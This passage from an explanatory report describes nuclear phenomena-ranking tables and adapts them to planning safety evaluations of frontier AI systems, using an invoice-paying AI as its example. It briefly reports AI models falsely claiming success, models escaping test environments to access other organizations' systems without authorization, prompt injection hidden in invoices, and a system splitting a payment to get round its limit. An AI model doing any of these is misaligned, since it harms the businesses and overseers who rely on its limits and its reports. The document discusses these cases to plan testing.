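# Designing a Phenomena Ranking Exercise for Frontier AI Safety Evaluation

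## How phenomena ranking works in nuclear safety

In a phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT), a panel of experts lists everything that could affect the outcome of a specified accident. The panel rates each entry on how strongly it affects that outcome and how well engineers can explain, measure and predict it. The term also refers to the exercise that produces the table. Nuclear engineers have used PIRTs since the late 1980s, mainly to decide which experiments to run and which parts of their accident simulations to improve.

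A reactor accident involves too many processes to study them all in equal depth. If a large coolant pipe breaks, water flashes to steam as the pressure falls, pumps lose performance, the fuel heats up, and emergency water reaches some parts of the core sooner than others. Each of these could occupy a whole research program. Hanson, Wilson and colleagues argue in *Development of a PIRT (Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table)* that examining every parameter and model in an accident simulation to the same depth is not cost-effective, so analysts should consider all plausible effects and then concentrate on those that dominate. Identifying the dominant effects takes judgment, because the experiments that would settle the question often haven't been run. A PIRT records that judgment and the reasons for it so that other people can check them.

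### Origin and later uses

*The role of the PIRT process in experiments, code development* (Wilson and Boyack, 1998) traces the PIRT to September 1988, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, revised its rule on emergency core cooling. The new rule let applicants use "best estimate" simulations, which aim at the most realistic prediction of an accident, provided they also worked out how uncertain the prediction was. To show that this was feasible, the NRC and its contractors developed a fourteen-step procedure called the code scaling, applicability and uncertainty method. The "code" is a system code, the computer program that simulates a reactor accident. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, by Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, gives an overview of the method. Its third step was to identify and rank phenomena. Analysts used the ranking to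 decide where to spend their effort in the uncertainty calculation that followed.

Hanson and colleagues carried out an early exercise of this kind on the L-Reactor at the Savannah River Site in the United States, for a scenario in which a main coolant pipe breaks clean through. Ranking is partly subjective even when it draws on experiments, so they had three panels prepare tables separately: an advisory group from universities, national laboratories and industry, a group of safety analysts in Idaho, and staff of the Savannah River laboratory. The advisory group then compared the tables and resolved most of the differences by technical argument. When it couldn't resolve a difference, it kept the disputed phenomenon and gave it the highest of the disputed ranks. About 27% of the plausible phenomena were ranked as dominant.

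The resulting table described the accident and the plant and did not depend on which system code an analyst might later choose. Hanson and colleagues saw that it could guide new experiments as well as calculations. In *Study of a Methodology of Identifying Important Research Problems*, Aoki, Takagi and colleagues (2013) later adapted the process from licensing to choosing research problems. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) applied it to spent fuel pools that lose their cooling or their water. The NEA's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table* gives research priority to phenomena that are both highly important to safety and highly uncertain.

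The NRC has since applied the method to new fuels. Its *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process* lists three exercises between 2019 and 2024. They covered chromium-coated cladding (the metal tube around the fuel), the behavior of new and more heavily used fuels in severe accidents, and fuel that breaks into fragments after long use. The NRC drew directly on the first exercise in its interim guidance for staff.

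An exercise can also end with few or no high priorities for further research, which is useful for a sponsor with a limited budget to know. Angelucci and Paci (2025), in *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table for Containment Phenomena during Severe Accidents*, found none, because researchers had already investigated every phenomenon on the list to some extent.

### The ten steps

Practice varies from one exercise to the next. The engineers who applied the method to the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan improved on an earlier scheme of Wilson's and wrote it out as ten steps, which *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRT) for Fukushima-daiichi Accident* gives in this order:

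1. Define the issue, meaning the problem that makes a ranking necessary.
2. Define the objective, meaning what the finished table will help to decide.
3. Define the scenario. This is one specified course of events, chosen to cover a wide range of possible accidents.
4. Divide the scenario into phases, because the importance of a phenomenon changes as the accident progresses.
5. Divide the plant into components, so that the panel can search for phenomena region by region.
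6. Define the figure of merit, the quantity or outcome against which the panel will judge importance. In a fire this might be the moment at which a particular cable fails.
7. Identify the plausible phenomena, using all available knowledge, including expert opinion. A phenomenon is plausible if it may have some influence on the figure of merit.
8. Rank each phenomenon for importance.
9. Rank each phenomenon for knowledge level, which nuclear engineers usually call the state of knowledge.
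10. Pick out the phenomena that need work. For the Fukushima engineers, that meant new or better models in a system code.

Ranking begins only at step 8, after the panel has a scenario and a figure of merit. Without these, a phenomenon's importance has no definite answer, and two experts who disagree may have different accidents in mind. The panel must also keep the rankings for importance and knowledge separate. A very important phenomenon may need no research because engineers already predict it well, and one that nobody understands can wait if it hardly affects the outcome. The priority phenomena, which call for research, are those ranked high in importance and low in knowledge.

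### Seven experts and four fires

By the mid-2000s, US nuclear plants could use fire simulations to show they met safety goals, and the NRC's validation work had suggested that the simulations needed improvement. The agency therefore ran its first PIRT on fire modeling. *A Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) Exercise for Nuclear Power Plant* records the exercise in detail, including the individual votes. Tara Olivier and Steven Nowlen of Sandia National Laboratories wrote the report, which the NRC published in November 2008.

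Nowlen led the discussions. The panel had seven members, five from the United States and one each from institutions in France and Scotland. Four had applied fire models to nuclear plants, and the other three were well-known fire scientists without that background. Over three meetings they worked through one scenario at a time. Each panelist ranked importance individually and gave reasons. Nowlen looked for agreement but did not force it, and where panelists still disagreed, the report gives both sides and identifies the panelists by code number. The panel ranked knowledge as a group. It also assessed how feasible it would be to obtain the missing data, which is not part of the ten steps, because the NRC wanted to know which improvements would be easy and which would be slow, expensive or likely to fail.

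There were four main scenarios, two of them with three variations each.

| Fire | Variations | Figure of merit |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical cabinet in the main control room | None | Whether and when operators have to abandon the room |
| Electrical cabinet in a switchgear room | Slow fire with the target cable nearby; the same fire with the cable higher up, inside a fire barrier; a violent electrical arc | Whether and when the target cable fails |
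| Lubricating oil in the turbine building, next to the control room | A burning pool of 53,000 liters; a high-pressure burning spray; the pool again | Damage to control-room equipment through a hole in the wall; for the last variation, collapse of the building's steel frame |
| Cables in the ring-shaped space around the reactor containment | None | Whether and when the cables of the redundant safety system fail |

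The panel started with the control-room fire and divided it into 44 phenomena in eight groups, ranging from airflow through the burning cabinet to hydrogen cyanide production. The priority phenomena included the transition from smoldering to open flame, the spread of fire beyond the first cabinet, the flare-up that may follow when someone opens the cabinet door, and the role of a plastic open-grate ceiling. In later scenarios, the panel defined phenomena more broadly and ranked fewer of them high. The number of priority phenomena per scenario is therefore a poor measure of which fire is hardest to predict, because part of the difference comes from the panel still getting used to the task.

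Much of the table's value comes from the reasons panelists gave for their votes. For example, four panelists gave high importance to the heat reaching the carpeted control-room floor near the burning cabinet, and two gave it low importance. The argument for a high rank was that the carpet is fuel and would give off a lot of smoke. One panelist who voted low agreed that the carpet could burn but expected the operators to have left by then. Averaging the votes would have produced a medium rank, which no panelist chose, and hidden the question of whether the operators would leave before the carpet burned.

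Panelists also disagreed about how strictly to read the figure of merit. In the oil pool scenario, where the concern was damage to control-room equipment, four panelists ranked carbon monoxide high because it could hamper the first attempts to fight the fire. Three ranked it low because firefighters wear protection and the gas does not harm equipment. Both positions make sense, but the high ranking depends on counting indirect causes of damage.

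The rankings changed with the scenario and the figure of merit. The panel thought sprinklers might help against a pool of burning oil, so it made their performance a priority phenomenon. It expected them to be useless against a high-pressure spray of the same oil, so it ranked their performance lower in that scenario. When the figure of merit for the pool fire changed from equipment damage to the collapse of the steel frame, smoke production no longer mattered, and the only remaining priority phenomenon was when the windows would break and let in air. The panel voted unanimously that the response of the steel was highly important, but did not make it a priority because research since the attacks of September 11, 2001 had produced adequate models and data.

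Taken across all the fires, the priority phenomena included:

- the performance of smoke detectors in congested spaces, and of detectors meant to catch a fire before it flames;
- sprinklers that pipes and equipment obstruct, or that face a very large oil fire;
- the spread and heat output of cable fires and electrical cabinet fires;
- the response of cables and other targets to the heat;
- the way people notice a fire and fight it.

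Much of this list involves obstructions. Common methods for predicting when a detector will respond assume that hot gas can rise and spread freely under a ceiling, but the panel saw photographs of real plants with pipes, gratings and false ceilings in the way.

The panelists disagreed most sharply about how well smoke detector response is understood. They agreed that detectors were important in most scenarios, because detection triggers everything people do about a fire. The exception was the control room, where they ranked detectors medium or low because they expected the operators, who are always present, to smell a fire before the detectors responded or soon after. Fire models can predict how smoke travels toward a detector, but modelers must then relate the smoke concentration there to when the alarm sounds. Some panelists considered this problem solved, citing formulas in standard engineering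 handbooks. Others replied that these formulas do not reflect how detectors actually behave, and that nobody should rely on them for very early fires or cluttered rooms.

The discussion reduced the disagreement but did not end it. Everyone accepted the formulas for a substantial fire under a flat, open ceiling. They also agreed that existing models could not predict the response of detectors that sample the air for the first traces of a fire, since most models start only once there are flames. The panel still disagreed about the cases between these two, which included three of its own four main scenarios. This is more useful for planning experiments than a vote count, because it shows under which conditions a test would change somebody's mind.

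Fighting the fire by hand seemed highly important in most scenarios. Nowlen explained that nuclear analysts usually use statistics from past fires to estimate the probability that a fire is still burning after a given time. The panelists found this approach questionable and doubted that better data would be easy to get, partly because experiments on people are difficult. They still kept firefighting in the table, along with the process of people sensing a fire.

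The panelists left most human decisions unranked, with a few exceptions in the control-room scenario. They discussed at length whether operators would call the fire brigade at the first alarm or check first that there was a fire. They decided that such choices lay outside fire modeling, and that fire models were unlikely to include human thinking in the foreseeable future. That was reasonable for an exercise meant to improve fire models, but the lack of a ranking does not mean that a decision is unimportant. How quickly someone calls the brigade may well determine how a fire ends, so the table is not a complete account of fire risk.

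### The melted cores at Fukushima Daiichi

The tsunami of March 11, 2011 knocked out the power at Fukushima Daiichi, and the cores of three reactors melted. To dismantle the plant, engineers need to know where the molten fuel went, but intense radiation keeps them from measuring much inside the reactors, so they depend on simulation. A Japanese national project first simulated the accident with two system codes, one of them the Modular Accident Analysis Program (MAAP), compared the results with plant measurements, and listed improvements the codes needed. The following fiscal year, it used a PIRT to check more objectively whether that list was correct and complete.

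The scenario was based on Unit 3, which showed both the typical phenomena of a severe accident and the operators' emergency measures, and it included some events specific to Units 1 and 2. It ran from automatic reactor shutdown to containment failure. *Phenomena Identification Ranking Table (PIRT) for the MAAP Enhancement Project* divides the scenario into four phases, separated by fuel rod degradation, movement of the molten core, and reactor vessel failure. Each phase had its own figure of merit, consisting of two quantities.

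| Phase | State of the reactor | Figure of merit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fuel rods heat up but have not yet failed | Highest temperature of the cladding; heat content of the fuel rods |
| 2 | Fuel rods melt inside the core | Heat content and average temperature of the core |
| 3 | Molten core drops to the bottom of the vessel | Highest temperatures of the vessel and of the molten material |
| 4 | Molten material enters the containment | Highest pressure and temperature in the containment |

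The engineers divided the plant into 16 components, following MAAP's division, and then brainstormed phenomena in two rounds. Staff of the manufacturers Hitachi-GE and Toshiba, who knew the reactors best, drew up a preliminary table, which outsiders then checked for omissions. The staff revised it in eight meetings with a committee on severe accidents from the Atomic Energy Society of Japan. Fuel specialists from the same society checked the entries on the core, and two US organizations with expertise in MAAP reviewed the whole table.

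The search produced 1,047 phenomena. The core accounted for 178 and the bottom of the reactor vessel for 163, while the isolation condenser, a cooling device found only in Unit 1, had 16. For the preliminary ranking, each of the manufacturers' engineers voted independently, and where the most common vote and the average vote gave different ranks, the group discussed the phenomenon. The later rounds of discussion and review also covered the ranks. The final table has 386 phenomena of high importance, 307 of medium and 354 of low. Of the high-importance phenomena, 328 are in five of the 16 components, all in places where molten fuel could have ended up.

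More than a third of the list is a lot to call highly important. Part of the explanation is the way of counting, since a phenomenon entered the total at the highest rank it reached in any of the four phases. The individual rows are more discriminating:

- **Core pressure** ranks high in every phase. It affects boiling and cooling at the start, and later on the way the vessel fails.
- **Core coolant temperature** ranks high in the first phase only. Once the water level has fallen and steam surrounds the rods, they lose little heat whatever the temperature of the coolant.
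- **Control rod temperature** reaches medium importance in the second phase, when melting fuel may touch the rods, and is otherwise low.

The experts classed 290 phenomena as known, 632 as partially known and 125 as unknown. Many of the unknowns arose because crews had pumped seawater into the reactors when fresh water ran out. There was little research on how salt affects molten fuel, corrosion or heat flow, despite decades of experiments on accidents with ordinary cooling water.

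The reaction of molten core material with water shows how the importance and knowledge rankings combine. Engineers had studied the reaction between water and zirconium, the main metal in the cladding, in many test projects, but they had not focused on how much hydrogen it produces after the fuel has melted. That amount depends on the surface, composition, shape and temperature of the melt, which are all highly uncertain. The experts ranked the reaction low in importance in the second phase, because little water is left in the core. They ranked it high in the third phase, when the melt meets water again as it falls, and classed the knowledge level as unknown. The melting of the fuel pellets ranks high in importance in both phases, but experimenters have studied it thoroughly and the experts classed it as known.

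The project then compared the 386 highly important phenomena with what MAAP already modeled, to find out where the code needed work. The table served only that purpose. When the Atomic Energy Society of Japan wanted priorities for predicting the release of radioactive material, its committee drew up another PIRT, with three phases instead of four. Suehiro and Okamoto (2017) describe it in *Development of Source Term PIRT of Fukushima Daiichi NPPs Accident*.

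### What an AI version would deliver

People who test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also have more to examine than they have time for. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text and other data rather than programming its behavior rule by rule, and they discover much of what it can do and tends to do only after training. It responds to written requests with text, which may include computer code or commands for other software.

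An AI system is a model together with its instructions, tools, memory, surrounding software and safeguards. The distinction between model and system matters for safety because one model can be part of very different systems. The same mistake can do far more damage when the model works overnight on a company's software, with permission to change files and run programs, than when it answers questions in a chat window.

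An evaluation is a planned test that yields evidence about a capability or behavior of an AI model or system. A capability is something the model can do, such as finding a security flaw in a program, while a behavior is something it tends to do, such as claiming success on a task it has failed. To test for false claims of success, an evaluator might set an impossible task and count how often the model reports that it failed. One such test is manageable, but there is no obvious limit to the behaviors someone might want to test, in every kind of system and under every kind of instruction.

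No one appears to have published a PIRT of a frontier AI model. An AI version would produce the same kind of table as the nuclear cases, listing each phenomenon with a rank for importance, a rank for knowledge and the reasons for both. Suppose the scenario is the overnight software job, and the figure of merit is whether a harmful change reaches the company's customers. A panel might rank false claims of success high in importance because the human reviewer in the morning reads little besides the system's own summary. It might rank knowledge of them low if earlier tests had covered only tasks much shorter than a night's work. The reviewer's habits would have their own row because they can also change the outcome. The panel might rank clumsy wording in the summary low in importance and drop it from the plan.

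The evaluation team would then build its next test around false claims of success on long tasks. If the panel had ranked a phenomenon high in both importance and knowledge, the team could go straight to a safeguard. If the panel had split, as the fire experts did over smoke detectors, the team could use each side's reasons to decide which conditions to test first.

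## Choosing the decision, the scenario and the figure of merit

The right scenario and figure of merit for an AI system both depend on what the sponsor wants to decide with the finished table.

### Starting from the decision

Suppose a company uses an AI system to read suppliers' invoices and draft payments, which a clerk checks and approves. The company is deciding whether to let the system send payments under $5,000 by itself. For this decision, it needs a table that ranks phenomena for this one system, with and without the new permission. The useful entries are those whose importance rises when the clerk stops checking. For example, misreading a bank account number might rank low while the clerk compares every draft with the invoice, but high if payments under $5,000 go out unchecked.

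The developer of the underlying model has to make the wider decision of whether to release it at all. Its users will include accountants, students and fraudsters, so the developer needs several scenarios and a table for each. The developer also has to look beyond the priority phenomena, because a well-understood danger may still be a reason to delay the release.

An evaluation team with six weeks of testing to allocate needs an extra column for feasibility, like the one the fire panel filled in, so that it can rule out tests that would finish too late to inform its decision. A research funder planning three years ahead would get little from a table tied to one model version, so the funder would define phenomena more broadly and look for those that rank low in knowledge across several scenarios.

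The NRC ran the fire exercise to plan research, so it gave low priority to well-understood phenomena. A developer that copied that format for a release decision would rank the dangers it understands best at the bottom of the list.

The sponsor should therefore write a decision statement before anyone drafts a scenario. The statement names who will decide, the options, the date, and the kind of finding that would change the choice. For the invoice system, it might read: "By March 1, the finance director will decide whether the system may send payments under $5,000 immediately, may send them after a one-day delay, or must keep waiting for a clerk. She will not allow immediate payment if a priority phenomenon remains untested."

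### Duties that a ranking could serve

Some decisions of this kind already fall under legal or voluntary duties. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. Developers can follow the Code of Practice that the European Commission released in July 2025 or comply in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The obligations took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. The first formal requests for information were made on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter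 #115*, 2026).

Measure 3.3, on systemic risk modeling, is the part of the Code closest to a ranking exercise. Companies that sign the Code commit to using "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" and to building on the scenarios they developed under Measure 2.2 (text as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). Measure 2.2 requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define the state of the art and that experts have not agreed on what it is.

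A ranking exercise could supply material for Measures 3.3 and 3.4 but would not satisfy either by itself. Measure 3.3 requires a model of how harm comes about, and Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of its probability and severity. A PIRT provides neither. However, Measure 3.1 lists expert panels among the ways of gathering information, and the ranks would show which parts of a risk model need the most care. The Code also ties this work to a decision, since under Measure 4.2 a developer may proceed with a model only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable.

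Measure 8.1 of the EU GPAI Code of Practice helps identify who makes the decision. It requires developers to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The risk owner is the obvious person to sign the decision statement.

Developers' own safety frameworks overlap with the Code, because every signatory must adopt one and reassess it at least once a year after putting a model on the market. OpenAI, for example, has set out how its safety work matches the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) criticizes such frameworks for setting thresholds on what a model can do rather than on the resulting risk. It argues that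 capability-based analysis often misses how attackers behave, what they target and exactly how the harm would occur. A ranking exercise can include all of these as phenomena, alongside the capability itself.

In the United States the comparable commitments are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that each company should have: internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The companies added dates in December, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January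 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

The January date probably leaves too little time for a full ranking exercise. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they will have to choose which controls to examine first. A table that ranks the things that could defeat each control, and shows how well each of those things is understood, would help them choose.

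### Writing the scenario down

The subject of the scenario should be an AI system rather than a bare model, and Jackson and colleagues take the same position. The Code applies to models, but its signatories agree to consider the system architecture, the software around the model and the computing power available while it runs.

For the invoice system, a specification might look like this:

| What to fix | Entry for the invoice system |
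|---|---|
| Model version | One named release, with a limit on computing time per invoice |
| Instructions | The company's standing text on payment rules and when to ask a clerk |
| Tools and permissions | Can read the mailbox and supplier records and send payments under $5,000; may not change a supplier's bank details |
| Users | Two clerks, plus anyone who can email an invoice, including fraudsters |
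| Length of task | One working day, about 400 invoices, with memory carried from one to the next |
| Safeguards | A daily spending cap, a program that flags unusual payments, and a log that a clerk reads each morning |
| End | Thirty days after the last payment, whether or not anyone has found an error |

Each row can change the ranks. If the system keeps no memory between invoices, a false note it makes in the morning cannot affect the afternoon's payments. If the scenario ends when the last payment leaves the company, the panel has no reason to consider how quickly the bank can recall the money.

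The row on users is easy to fill in too narrowly. People who never log in can still influence the system, because it reads what they send. Users may also differ in how much access they have. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that developers have mostly tested for standard public release and have paid less consistent attention to trusted access programs, which give vetted users wider access than the public. A model may be safe enough for one group but not the other, so each group needs its own scenario.

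Permissions need two entries, one for what the system is allowed to do and one for what it is technically able to do. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. A panel working from a specification with only the line "no internet access" would have left such events out. If the specification reads "the instructions forbid internet access, and a firewall blocks most of it," the panel can rank the firewall's weakness as a phenomenon.

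If a sponsor wants several related scenarios, changing one thing at a time, as the fire exercise mostly did, helps readers see why a rank changed. For the invoice system, the sponsor could keep every row and change only the payment limit.

### Comparing figures of merit

"The model causes harm" is a poor figure of merit for the ranking. A panelist who is thinking about terrorists will rank a model's knowledge of chemistry higher than one who is thinking about invoices, even if they agree on every fact. The phrase also specifies no amount or period, so a system that misdirects $40 a year counts the same as one that empties an account in an afternoon. Panelists could disagree about whether the model caused a bad payment that a clerk approved. Almost any behavior can lead to some harm, so a conscientious panel would rank most of its list high and the table would not help anyone choose.

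A good figure of merit bears on harm, so that the decision-maker would care if it changed. It has a unit and a time span, and someone can observe or at least estimate it. It must also leave open how the harm happens. "Payments misdirected by hidden instructions in an invoice" fails this test because it makes hidden instructions important by definition and excludes payments misdirected because the system misread an account number. "Payments to a wrong account" covers both causes, so the panel can judge which matters more.

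Four candidates come up readily for AI systems, and they do unevenly on these tests:

| Candidate | Bears on harm | Can be observed or estimated | Unit and time span | Leaves the mechanism open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events per number of sessions | Yes, but small and large harms count alike | Yes if events are common; rare ones need an estimate | Wrongful payments per 10,000 invoices, counted after 30 days | Yes |
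| Added success of a malicious user over a baseline | Yes, for deliberate misuse | Yes, in trials with a comparison group | Percentage points, within a set number of days | In part; accidents do not count |
| Time to detect and reverse a harmful act | Yes, if the act is reversible | Yes, in drills | Hours from the act to its reversal | Yes, but it ignores how often such acts occur |
| Benchmark score | Only indirectly | Yes, cheaply | Percent correct, usually with no time span | No |

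For the decision about payments under $5,000, a count of **harmful events** is the best of the four. Its main weakness is that such events are rare. If the true rate is one wrongful payment in 10,000 invoices, and errors occur independently, a test with 10,000 invoices has about a 37% chance of showing none. A team would need roughly 30,000 invoices without a wrongful payment to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. The panel can still rank phenomena against a rate that nobody has measured, as nuclear panels do with accidents that have never happened, but it should treat that rate as an estimate. If the size of errors varies a lot, the company could measure harm in dollars instead, as Murray and colleagues do for cyberattacks.

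**Added success** suits a developer worried about misuse. Suppose fraudsters succeed in 2 of 100 attempts without the model and 9 of 100 with it. The model raises the success rate by seven percentage points, or makes success four and a half times as likely. A rise from 0.02% to 0.09% has the same ratio but adds very little fraud, so the sponsor must specify whether "added success" means the difference or the ratio.

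It must also specify the baseline. Murray and colleagues use attackers with little or no AI as theirs. A developer may have good reason to compare its model with rival models already on sale, but it will usually report a smaller increase, and the two figures measure different things. GovAI considers biological risk evaluations hard to compare between developers partly because their baselines differ.

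Added success can also be measured at a step before any harm occurs. Murray and colleagues cite research that begins with a hypothetical finding, such as a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. The researchers then have to estimate separately how much this raises the probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker. If the figure of merit is the students' success, phenomena that affect only later steps, such as the difficulty of releasing the virus, will rank low.

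**Time to detect and reverse** needs a rule for acts that nobody discovers. If the team leaves them out of the average, the average will be too short for a system whose mistakes are hard to spot. One solution is to count every undiscovered act as taking the full thirty days. The measure does not work for harms that nobody can undo, such as publishing a password or a dangerous recipe.

A **benchmark score**, the result on a fixed set of test problems, is the easiest figure of merit to obtain but the weakest candidate. A clerk, a bank or a spending cap can't change the model's score, so a panel that followed the rules would have to rank all three as unimportant. Murray and colleagues treat scores as indicators that experts use to estimate how likely each step toward harm is. In a ranking exercise, scores belong with the evidence for the knowledge level, where they show what testers have already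 measured.

### When one figure is not enough

Some decisions depend on two outcomes that a single number can't measure. The finance director may accept a few wrongful payments a year if the company can recover the money the next morning, but reject even one if it can't. She needs both the number of wrongful payments and the time it takes to reverse them.

The same phenomenon can then have two different ranks. A log that omits the reason for each payment does not change how many payments go wrong, so it ranks low on the count. It ranks high on the time to reverse them, because a clerk who cannot see why the system paid someone will take longer to notice a problem. Misread account numbers have the opposite ranks. They may cause most of the wrongful payments, but the unpaid supplier soon complains, so recovery is no slower than for other errors. The table should show both ranks, because a combined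 rank of "medium" would be wrong on both measures.

A scenario may also need phases. The invoice system's scenario divides naturally when the bank accepts a payment. Until then, the outcome depends on how the system reads invoices and applies the company's rules. Once the money has gone, it depends on who notices a wrong payment. Each phase can have its own figure of merit, as in the Fukushima exercise.

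Each added phase or figure of merit takes more panel time. With 40 phenomena, one phase and one figure, each panelist casts 40 importance votes. With two phases and two figures for each, that rises to 160, and panelists are unlikely to give careful reasons for that many. A sponsor could start with one figure per phase and add another only if it expects some ranks to differ between the figures and the difference could affect the decision.

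### The objection that scenarios have no bound

Unlike the invoice system, which does one job in one company, a general-purpose model can do thousands of jobs, and people will find uses for it that the developer never considered. Jackson and colleagues argue that risk methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries work because engineers can specify and bound the ways those systems fail, which they cannot do for frontier AI. On this view, a PIRT of a frontier model is impossible because nobody can list the scenarios it would have to cover.

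Reactor accidents are less tidy than this contrast suggests, as the seawater at Fukushima showed, and nuclear panels also use one scenario to represent many. Still, a reactor has one purpose and a known design, and its engineers can at least list the places where something might break. AI models differ from reactors enough that a single table for "the model" would be meaningless.

Murray and colleagues accept that the space of risks is vast, but say analysts neither can nor need to model every scenario. They sort scenarios by attacker, target and attack route, and select the most relevant combinations. They require the selection to represent enough of the risk space to support a decision on whether to release a model.

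A ranking exercise could instead sort scenarios by the system's permissions and the type of user, which also covers accidents. The system might only answer questions, prepare work for a person to approve, or act alone. The user might be ordinary, malicious, or vetted with extra access. From these nine combinations, a developer might choose five, pairing ordinary users with every permission level and malicious users with the lowest and highest. Comparing the rankings across the five would show whether a phenomenon becomes more important with more permission, with malicious users, or with both.

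The developer has to declare the other four combinations as gaps, along with any features that every chosen scenario shares. If each scenario has a single copy of the system working alone, the tables contain no evidence about many copies working together. A phenomenon that ranks low in all five scenarios may still be important in a sixth, and a reader who doesn't know where the gaps are could be reassured by the low ranks. Developers who follow the Code can declare the gaps under Measure 7.2, which already requires them to report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risks would no longer hold.

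This reply works well when the sponsor controls the system. The company with the invoices knows the permissions and most of the users, and can forbid whatever its scenarios don't cover. A developer releasing a model to the public has much less control, and none over copies that people download and modify. It can use the family of scenarios to find dangers and plan tests, but not to show that the rest of the space is safe. When an incident occurs outside the family, the developer should add a scenario and have the panel rank it.

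## Listing the behaviors that could matter

Once the sponsor has fixed the scenario and the figure of merit, the panel lists every phenomenon that could change that figure. The panel will rank only the phenomena on this list. A panel for an AI system can search one component at a time, as nuclear panels do, but will find it harder to separate one phenomenon from another.

### Dividing the system

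Analysts can divide a reactor into its vessels and pipes. An AI system also has parts, but nobody can usefully take apart the most important one, the trained model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such a model with a power grid. Engineers can diagram a grid's generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates mathematically, but a neural network has no comparable parts.

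The panel can treat the model as one component and divide up the system around it. This gives eight components: the trained model, its instructions, memory, tools, surrounding software, safeguards, users, and any other AI agents it interacts with. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. The surrounding software, which developers often call scaffolding, assembles the text the model receives and passes its output to the tools.

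The panel then pairs each component with each phase of the scenario, which gives 16 cells for the invoice system. For each cell, it asks what could change the figure of merit, which is the number of wrongful payments before the bank accepts a payment and the time to detect and reverse a wrongful payment after that.

| Component | Before the bank accepts the payment | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Misreads an account number | Omits the reason for a payment from the log |
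| Instructions | Vague rule on when to ask a clerk | No rule that doubtful payments need a note |
| Memory | False note about a supplier, carried over to later invoices | The same note, which makes a wrong payment look correct |
| Tools | Supplier records out of date | Slow procedure for recalling money |
| Surrounding software | Drops a digit when converting a scanned invoice | Attaches log entries to the wrong invoices |
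| Safeguards | Filter for unusual payments misses a new kind of fraud | Alert reaches the clerk a day late |
| Users | Fraudster hides instructions in an invoice | Clerk skims the log |
| Other agents | Supplier's AI system sends an invoice twice | Supplier's AI system accepts an overpayment without comment |

The company runs only one AI system, but the last row still has entries because suppliers may use AI to write their invoices. If the panel leaves a cell empty, it should note why, so that a reviewer can tell the cell wasn't overlooked.

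If the panel fills the cells one at a time, it can miss problems that arise between them. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, warn that issues which look minor to the people responsible for each component can add up to harm. The panel should therefore also follow one invoice through the whole system and ask at each handover what could go missing or change. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give the example of a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because its scaffolding does not pass on all the error messages. Someone who examined only the model would attribute the failure to the model's poor programming.

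If the panel asks only what could go wrong, it will mostly hear about mistakes. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend also looking for harmful successes, where a system completes its task in a way nobody meant to allow. For example, an invoice system with a $5,000 limit might pay an $8,000 invoice in two installments of $4,000. The researchers expect such successes to cause more harm than errors do and to be harder to find, because standard tests mostly check whether a system does what its designers specified.

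### What counts as one phenomenon

Lists grow quickly when the panel divides phenomena finely. *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRT) for Fukushima-daiichi Accident* has five entries for heat passing between the cooling water and different parts of the core: the fuel cladding, the boxes around the fuel, the control rods, the tie plates and the spacers. Six more cover heat passing between parts of the core and gas. Divisions like these helped bring the total to 1,047. A panel could likewise split misread invoices by language, file format and field until it had a hundred entries, too many to discuss in the time available.

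A workable rule is to split an entry only if its parts might receive different ranks or need different tests. A misread account number sends money to a stranger, while a misread invoice date may do no harm, so they need separate entries. Misread account numbers in French and German invoices can share an entry until someone has a reason to expect a difference.

The panel can also work in two stages, listing broad behaviors first and detailed ones second. Fichot, Carénini and colleagues did this in *Elaboration of a Phenomena Identification Ranking Table (PIRT)* (2020), for a strategy of keeping a molten core inside the reactor vessel. They consulted the developers of nine simulation codes, starting with broad variables and moving on to detailed properties and processes. For two of the risks they studied, they listed a detailed parameter only if its calculated impact exceeded 10%. An AI panel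 could likewise start with "misreads the invoice" and subdivide it only if it seems important. Before setting a broad entry aside, the panel should check that it doesn't contain one dangerous case among many harmless ones.

### Capabilities, behaviors, causes and conditions

Panelists may also describe the same problem at different levels:

- The **capability** might be finding a password in old emails.
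- The **behavior** might be using that password without permission.
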